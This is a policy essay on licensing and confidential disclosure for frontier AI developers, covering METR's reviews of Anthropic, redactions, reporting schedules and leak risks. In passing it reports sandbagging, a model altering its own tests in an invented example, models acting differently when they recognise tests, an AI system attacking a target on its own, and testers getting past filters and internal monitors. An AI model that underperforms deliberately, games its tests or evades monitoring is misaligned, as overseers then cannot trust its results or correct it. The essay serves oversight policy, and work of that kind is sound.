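A capability score means little unless the developer also discloses how it ran the test. A developer can get a low score by giving the model poor tools, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues therefore want a technical annex with the exact instructions, the software around the model and the scoring rules, so that others can repeat the test. They also want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions. Repeating tests costs money, and IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

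Deciding who should see tests of safeguards takes more care. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the filters and monitors that catch misuse. A developer can usually describe the training in public without exposing a particular weakness, but details of a filter may help people get round it. Some recipients should still see those details. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

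Misaligned behaviour means a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Developers look for it partly with "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have a chance to break the rules unobserved. Delaney and colleagues would add examples from ordinary work, such as a model tampering with a test to get a better score. They set a low threshold for reporting so that overseers hear about early warnings as well as confirmed cases.

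If a developer could lose its licence over anything it reported, it would have a reason to stop looking for problems. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sensibly proposes barring regulators from penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Regulators could still penalise it for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records.

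### What happens inside the company

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. For models at this stage, Delaney and colleagues want developers to consider whether the model might act harmfully on its own and whether a disloyal employee might misuse or steal it. For each danger, the developer would report on means, motive and opportunity. For example, it would report whether the model could sabotage the training of its successor, whether it shows any tendency to do so, and whether monitoring would catch it. Arguments that a model lacks the ability will weaken as models improve, so the developer needs evidence on all three.

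The developer would combine this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that internal use is acceptably safe. If something significantly undermined the safety case, the developer would have 14 days to give the regulator a new one. It would report slower changes quarterly. The developer would describe how it vets and monitors its staff in a separate confidential annex for the regulator, because a disloyal employee could exploit that information.

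Charnock and colleagues suggest more concrete questions, such as how long the model works without a person steering it and what share of changes to the system that trains frontier models a human expert reviews. Developers would publish a general report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. If a legislature wanted a short list, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the share of changes that experts review, the behaviour the developer monitors for and how it plans to respond, the safety measures in place, and how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones.

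Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would find these reports hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic, because a false report is risky only if somebody discovers the truth, and few outsiders can see these systems. Direct access is a better check, and it is feasible. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 METR examined the strongest models in use inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI).

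The share of research done by AI matters because rapid automation could leave governments too little time to respond. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may fail to recognise new threats, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government more information about AI's role in building new models.

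The group's August blueprint sets out how such reporting could work. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal regulator, modelled on those that listed companies file with the SEC. They would file another within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be ones an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous AI work and the share of AI's output that a person examined. Developers' own estimates of the labour saved would only supplement these figures. The public would receive summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight.

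Even an auditable figure can mislead a regulator. Suppose two developers each spend 60% of their research computing on experiments designed by AI. One uses AI to run routine variations, while the other's AI keeps finding better ways to train models. The regulator should therefore also ask each developer how much less computing it needs than a year earlier to reach the same test score. Delaney and colleagues include this measure.

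Charnock and colleagues warn that publicly revealing a developer's large shift of computing towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own research. That is a good reason to give the figure only to the regulator. Outsiders can still roughly check it, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that they can start estimating researcher numbers and how computing is distributed from public sources.

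McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to describe how they protect weights, training data and source code, and governments to adopt a common standard for judging those protections. They left data centre locations out of the proposed disclosures because a leaked list could help saboteurs. Inspectors can still visit data centres without a central database of addresses.

Incident reports need the shortest deadline. IAPS describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack outside its developer's intentions. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

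Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposed that companies report material AI incidents to investors on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for major events. But a dangerous incident may not be material to investors, and immediate publication could reveal a weakness before the developer fixes it. A safer rule would require the developer to tell the regulator within days and publish an account after fixing the problem.

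An overseer can check that the model in use is the one that passed the tests without holding a copy of the weights. The developer can file a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. Approved evaluators would run the model on the developer's computers, and an inspector could later recalculate the fingerprint to check that it matches. Because even a small update changes the fingerprint, the developer would also have to log each version and explain what changed.

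### When each duty begins

The 2024 proposal would have required developers to register a model just before release, which leaves out the whole period of internal use. A licence could impose duties earlier, but the developer would have less to report. Before training starts, it can disclose only its plans: the expected compute, the types of data, the training method and the security measures. The regulator could refuse permission to train because of poor security, but it could not yet judge the finished model.

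Once staff can use a working version, the developer can also report test results. Anthropic allowed 24 hours for alignment testing before it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. A licence could require a longer period and let outside evaluators take part. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

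Release is the natural time for public summaries and a final check of safeguards. It is also a regulator's last chance to keep an open-weight model out of general circulation. If Congress gave officials the power to block unsafe models, as in the Senate draft that Stan reported, they would need up-to-date test results to use it well.

After release, users find new abilities and new ways around the safeguards, so the developer must keep reporting. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would also cover developers' activities over the next six months. McKernon and colleagues preferred two updates a year because they thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers. Six months now looks too long, since a developer could start using a model internally and release it between two updates.

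### License the model or the company?

Drug regulators approve each drug, while bank regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because a change in a company's security or monitoring can make an existing product dangerous overnight. (Ball joined the White House's science office after they wrote the paper.)

They also doubt that a law can reliably identify the dangerous models. In 2024 OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the leading Californian proposal, which covered models based on their training compute, would almost certainly not have covered it. Developers also retrain and combine existing models, so requiring a filing for each "new model" would lead to arguments about what counts as new. Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government could steal a training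 method, or a disloyal employee could sabotage the company's safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. These companies might regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find. They might also disclose any major decision likely to make their systems much more capable or dangerous, whether or not they call the result a new model.

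A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They admit that they have no very good answer if developers that spend less can build dangerous models too.

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation combines the two approaches. It covers a company that has started or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because a company must meet both tests, one that builds an equally capable model with less computing would not be covered until the regulator changed the threshold. Covering companies that meet either test would close this gap but would also include some less capable developers.

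Licensing the company suits most of the disclosures in the schedule, since security, internal use and automated research continue between releases. But some market protections apply to individual products. Immunity from lawsuits over a model's errors, for example, should depend on documents about that model. A legislature could therefore license the company and require its file to include a separate entry for each model.

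### A worked filing

Suppose an invented developer, Alder Labs, spends $3 billion a year on AI research and wants to release a model called Alder 4. It trained the model on 40,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40% of that on average, so the training compute was:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations

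Alder Labs used 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶, plus another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. If the law counts those additional operations, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold, and a 10% measurement error could put it on either side. A licence based on the company's spending would cover Alder Labs in any case.

| Disclosure | What the regulator sees | What approved evaluators see | What the public sees |
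|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Both figures, with chip records | Nothing | That the company has filed the figures |
| Data sources | A full list, with samples available on site | The types of biological data | The main types of data |
| Architecture and training methods | The general design, and a statement that training did not penalise the model's written reasoning | Whether people can read the reasoning | Nothing |
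| Capability tests | 12 successes in 20 simulated break-ins, with full methods | The same, plus access to repeat the tests | The score and a general description |
| Tests of safeguards | Testers got past a filter after nine hours, with details of how | The same | Testers found a weakness, and the company fixed it |
| Signs of misaligned behaviour | Three cases in which the model altered its own tests, with logs | The same | The number of cases and a short description |
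| Internal use | 900 staff have access, and the model can edit training code and work alone for 20 hours | Details of the monitoring system, so that they can attack it | The main uses and safeguards |
| Share of research done by AI | AI-designed experiments use 60% of research computing, up from 35% last quarter, and people review 30% of AI's changes to training code, down from 80% | The review rate and a sample of the changes | The review rate |
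| Security measures | The full plan, with staff vetting in a separate annex | Nothing | That an inspection took place |
| Incidents | The model used a password it found to open private files, with a full log | The log | A short account after the repair |
| Model weights | The fingerprint | Access to run the model on the company's computers | Nothing |

The figures on AI research should worry the regulator most. If the company considered the change material, it should have reported it within four business days under the blueprint's timetable, not in the quarterly filing. Rivals can see that human review has fallen, but not how much research computing AI uses.

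The regulator can then compare the unreviewed code changes with the three cases in which Alder 4 altered its own tests. If any of those changes affected the software that scored the simulated break-ins, the result of 12 out of 20 would be unreliable, and approved evaluators would have to repeat the test before the company released the model.

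## How much would oversight gain?

Confidential access to a frontier developer's records can change an overseer's view of the risk. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let the nonprofit evaluator METR read private material for assessments published in October and November 2026. METR's conclusions were less reassuring than those Anthropic's public documents suggested. But METR could not compel Anthropic to answer questions or act on the answers, and a licensing authority without those powers would have the same problem.

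### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the catastrophic risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic also gave METR a fuller private version. In the published report, the company argued that severe misalignment it had not noticed was very unlikely, and that its safeguards, including automated monitoring of how staff use the models, would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

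In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

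Someone who read only the public version could also have concluded that the risk was low, but because of good monitoring, which can keep working as models improve. If a model is safe because it is weak, that is little evidence that its successor will be safe. A regulator deciding whether to license the next model would need to know which of these reasons explained the low risk.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's account, so they could find gaps in its argument but not examples that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was reviewing the text.

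### The November assessment

METR had much more access for its next assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither sought nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

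METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR could date them by the day most employees gained access. It compared growth in the index scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

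| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than other companies' models. All the figures cover well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade, and progress on messier work could be slower.

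METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the true speed was 1.9 times the old one, simply subtracting AI's share of the increase would leave about 1.2 times. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

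The internal data changed the headline figure surprisingly little. An Anthropic system card had already put it at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), a small difference compared with the uncertainty. The internal records were more useful for explaining the acceleration, because outsiders would have struggled to rule out extra computing power as the cause.

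They also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

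The public sentence was defensible because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but a factor of 2, or two years of progress in one year, was also the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold on 10 November, nearly four months after the date the risk report covered.

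### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

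Redactions by companies had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the danger of AI agents going rogue inside four frontier developers. Apart from redactions noted in the report, none of the four removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, because evidence about a company's rate of progress is much more closely tied to its training methods than evidence about how its agents behave is.

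Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from these figures which lines of research are productive. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's profits. White (2026) gave both reasons on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of Britain's House of Commons that had asked for the full report. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off".

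### What companies publish when they can choose

When disclosure is mostly voluntary, companies publish much less than METR saw. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

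The fall doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy, because the researchers changed some questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can answer most of the questions and stay in business, though IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

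The index counts a company's disclosures but doesn't check whether they are true or whether the model is safe. It would also have missed the gap METR found in August, because Anthropic had published an answer to the question.

### Is frontier AI regulable in the way drugs are?

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), examine what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run experiments and a government decides from the results whether to allow the product. Approval regulation works best when regulators can identify the product, measure its risks, and observe how the company develops and tests it. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, but confidential disclosure would help it meet some of them.

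A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but a developer can change an AI model's weights, instructions or tools, and each change may alter what the model can do. A digital fingerprint identifies the weights but not the software around them. The developer may also use the most dangerous version only internally and never release it as a product. Disclosing when staff gained access to a model would at least let the regulator know that it exists.

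Measuring the risk is much harder. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes the way a drug trial counts patients who fall ill. Tests for smaller failures have a statistical limit. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a model that did ten million tasks would be expected to misbehave ten times.

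That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell also stress dangers whose probability nobody can sensibly estimate. More paperwork from the developer does not solve this. Even with good access, METR's result for a fairly simple measurement was still uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

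A licence could help oversight most by making development and testing observable. American drug companies must send the FDA their plans before they test a new drug on people, and doctors outside the company usually run the trials. An AI developer tests its model on its own computers and could repeat a test until it liked the result. A regulator could require advance notice of important tests and automatic logs of every run, including those the developer abandoned.

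### Self-reported information

Sending a statement to a regulator doesn't make it true, and even honest companies can rely on weak evidence. METR (2026) found an example in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report with the help of non-public material. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of AI. METR thought the answers were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

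Reviewers can catch errors of this kind by reading a company's argument, but they need the underlying records to catch a missing fact, and they may have to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI announced that it had fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. A regulator would also need to check such repairs.

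Companies may also stop recording what they have to report. A developer that must disclose every failed safety test can run fewer tests, and one that must hand over written warnings can have staff raise them by phone instead. This danger is greatest for information that has no commercial use. A developer will keep tracking how much computing it uses and how its models score because it needs this information to build better models, but it could drop a staff survey about risk without hurting its business.

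METR's main estimate relied on records that Anthropic had business reasons to keep, which makes that kind of measurement a good basis for a reporting duty. For other measurements, a law would have to specify which tests to run and which records to keep. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed protection for truthful disclosures. This would reduce developers' temptation to stop looking for problems but would not remove it, because a bad finding could still delay a release.

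### Staff and the power to act

METR's November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time to study one question at one company. If a regulator repeated it every three months at five developers, it would need about 11 full-time people for that question alone. Repeat visits should go faster, but the regulator would also have to cover security, misuse and everything else in the licence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

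Gyges's September charge about independence now looks weaker, because METR has since published two sets of findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The point about authority has held up better. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing.

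Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. But as the November redactions showed, a company can give up control over an evaluator's conclusions and still control how much of the evidence anyone else sees. The evaluator also can't stop a release, whereas a licensing authority could refuse permission until its questions were answered, if the law gave it that power and it had staff able to judge the answers.

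### Should the regulator or the public see more?

A regulator has a good claim to see more than the public does. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence because it could help competitors, but that reason largely disappears if an official reads the evidence and keeps it confidential. The Commons committee's chair made this argument on 4 December in reply to Anthropic's refusal. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) accepts that there was a case for not publishing the material and asks for a confidential copy by 11 December.

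Early access would also have mattered. A regulator entitled to the private risk report could have read in August that Anthropic might already have passed a factor of two, and could have asked for the data immediately. The public had to wait until November and could then complain, but only an authority with legal powers could have made Anthropic delay a model.

The case for public scrutiny is that the regulator may get it wrong. It may be understaffed, too friendly with the companies it licenses or under orders not to slow the industry down, and if everything it sees is secret, nobody outside can tell. Outsiders caught the Canadian regulator's mistake over OxyContin by reading released trial reports. They have less opportunity to check the regulation of frontier AI, because the White House has not even published its framework for reviewing models.

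The ambiguity of the evidence is another reason to have more people read it. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani report that METR's team disagreed about some of it. A regulator working alone could settle on whichever interpretation caused it the least trouble. The Commons committee knew what to ask for only because METR had published its conclusions and disclosed how much was missing.

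Regulators therefore have a better claim than the public to the raw evidence, but the public has a strong claim to the regulators' conclusions and reasons. A licensing law could adopt METR's practice and require the regulator to state whether each decision depends on evidence it cannot publish. Readers would then know how much they were taking on trust. A second team with the same access would have to repeat the work to find out whether the regulator deserved that trust.

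## Which disclosures would help others build dangerous models?

Disclosing model weights and training methods would help others most. An outsider who gets a dangerous model's weights can run it the same day, and one who gets the training methods can build a similar model sooner and more cheaply. Safety policies, compute totals and accounts of past incidents would help much less. The harm from a leak also depends on how soon others would have caught up without it. In 2026, catching up usually takes about three to seven months.

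### What an outsider could do with each disclosure

A rival company or a government may have thousands of chips and good engineers but lack some of the leader's methods. A criminal group may have only a chatbot subscription and enough money to rent a few chips. The table roughly ranks disclosures from most to least dangerous.

| Disclosure | What a rival developer or government could do | What a small criminal group could do |
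|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, study it and train it further | Run it on rented chips and strip out its safeguards |
| Training methods and code | Build a similar model sooner and with less computing | Little, because it can't afford the training run |
| Full results of dangerous-capability tests | See which abilities are within reach and train a model on the tests | Learn which requests and tools work |
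| Unrepaired weaknesses in safeguards | Get answers that the developer meant to block | The same |
| Data sources | Collect similar data | Little |
| Figures on research progress | Guess which lines of research are working | Nothing |
| Compute totals | Estimate what a similar model would cost | Nothing |
| Incident summaries, after repair | Learn roughly what the model can do | Try an old trick on other models |
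| Safety policies | Learn when the developer would slow down | Almost nothing |

Disclosing a model's weights would help others most, because the weights contain the result of all the earlier work. Someone who has only the methods must still pay for the training run, but can skip many of the failed experiments that led to those methods.

Test results are harder to classify. A score of 12 successes in 20 simulated break-ins shows that a model can hack, but not how to make it do so. Disclosing the exact instructions and tools used in the test would let others repeat the attack. A criminal group that can use the model but can't train one could do more harm with these details than with the training methods.

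Disclosing even a compute total carries some risk. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included some models that had advanced the frontier. He acknowledged that publishing this had a competitive downside. A rival can't work out the training method from the number, but it learns that a frontier model may be within its budget.

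The number is still worth having, because overseers gain much more from it than rivals do. McCandlish said reliance on a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

### Why training methods matter more in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities, though computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if methods produce most of the gains, a leaked method is worth more than it was when developers improved models mainly by buying more chips.

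Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers can match a model's abilities a year later with a sixth of the computing. This gives a way to convert a saving in computing into time. If a method cuts the computing needed by a factor of *s*, it is worth 12 × ln *s* / ln 6 months of progress. For a threefold saving:

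12 × 1.10 / 1.79 ≈ 7.4 months

Suppose a group can afford a tenth of the computing that a frontier model took. If it could use the field's improvements as they arrived, it would have to wait about 15 months to train an equal model. Learning a secret method that cut the computing needed by two-thirds would shorten the wait to about eight months, and getting the model's weights would eliminate it.

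This probably overstates what a small group would gain, because many methods save little in small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model at a time, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. By the same conversion, the secret would give the small group about three weeks of progress and the large developer about nine months.

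A method also loses value faster when the whole field speeds up. If efficiency gains came twice as fast, as METR estimated for the growth in Anthropic's test scores, they would reach 36-fold a year, and a threefold saving would be worth less than four months of progress.

### How soon would others catch up anyway?

Open-weight models show how quickly a capability spreads without a leak. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

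Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla supports open AI, so it has some reason to favour a short estimate, but Raschka's figure is even shorter.

Open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April. Some of the index scores rest on only a few tests, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs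 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A short lag limits the commercial loss from a leak. In the earlier illustration, a developer earned a premium of $1 billion a month until rivals caught up. If they would have caught up in three months anyway, a leak of the weights on the first day costs the developer at most $3 billion, and a leak two months later costs $1 billion. The same reasoning applies to public harm that builds up steadily. If criminals would use the model to steal $50 million a month through fraud, releasing it to them three months early costs the public about $150 million.

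The lag also limits how much a leaked method can help a developer. A threefold saving may equal seven months of progress, but a developer three months behind can gain at most three months on the model it is trying to match. It could gain more later by using the method on its own next model.

The group with a tenth of the computing power may gain nothing directly from a leaked method. It would still need eight months to train its own model, and it could probably download an equally capable one in three to seven months. Leaked methods are therefore most dangerous in the hands of the few developers already close to the frontier, and if one of them publishes its weights, everyone else benefits too.

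All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became public. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an unreleased model leaked, outsiders would gain more time than his figures suggest. Anthropic's recent pause in the general release of new advanced models could add to that extra time.

### When a short lag doesn't limit the harm

Some capabilities can do most of their damage as soon as attackers get them. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in software that every bank uses, and the banks need three months to repair them. Attackers who get the model before the repairs are finished can do $20 billion of damage in two weeks. A leak on the first day would cost $20 billion whether rivals were three or twelve months behind. Without the leak, attackers would not get an equally capable model until the banks had finished their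 repairs.

If the lag were shorter than three months, the leak would matter less, but only because attackers would get the capability before the banks were ready even without it. Biological weapons are worse, since a single successful release could do the damage and nobody could distribute a fix afterwards.

Anthropic used its lead over open-weight models in roughly this way in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking abilities, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attacks.

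In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes him as an example of exaggeration. Lambert, who studies open models, had argued earlier in the autumn that a leak in April would have brought more incidents but would have been "an acceleration", not a step change in risk. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

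A series of serious flaws in widely used software then became known in October, and Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. The mild effects of GLM-5.3 are weaker evidence for his view than they seem, because defenders had already spent months repairing the flaws that Mythos found. We can infer little from them about what would have happened if attackers had obtained the same ability in April. His stronger argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

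### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered the first general theory of this question for AI research. Publishing a discovery helps people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent the misuse, so the effect depends on which group gains more. They suggested looking at:

- whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway
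- how well each side can understand and use it
- how many people would work on a defence
- whether a good defence exists
- how cheaply that defence can reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders on balance, because the software's maker can send a fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own discoveries. No such fix can stop forged messages from fooling people.

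On these tests, a safety policy is easy to publish because attackers gain almost nothing from it. A training method is a poor candidate for disclosure because rivals can use it immediately, and knowing how a developer trained a dangerous model does not protect a hospital from that model. Open weights help both attackers and defenders. The AI Security Institute lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among their benefits, and Lambert thinks open models help keep attack and defence in balance. But if others strip the safeguards from an open model, its developer can't restore them.

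AI has since weakened the case for disclosure even in software. Mozilla publishes fixes to its Firefox browser before they reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from those fixes to the flaws. With about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read the files of anyone who merely opened a malicious page. It compromised six recent versions of Firefox this way.

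The attacker would still have to lure people to the page, as Lambert notes. But the experiment shows that a fix published before the update is released can help attackers before it protects users. So if a licence requires developers to publish an incident after fixing it, the fix should count only once it has reached users. That may take hours for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it may never fully happen for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the old copy.

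The most ambitious argument for openness comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the group's plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Everyone could see the code, designs and measurements that any AI researcher can see, and could run the same experiments. If one country disliked the other's work, the two would discuss the work and perhaps ban it. Cotra, who helped lead METR's study of four frontier developers, is sympathetic. Outsiders could learn much more about dangerous research than they do from occasional reports, and early enough to object.

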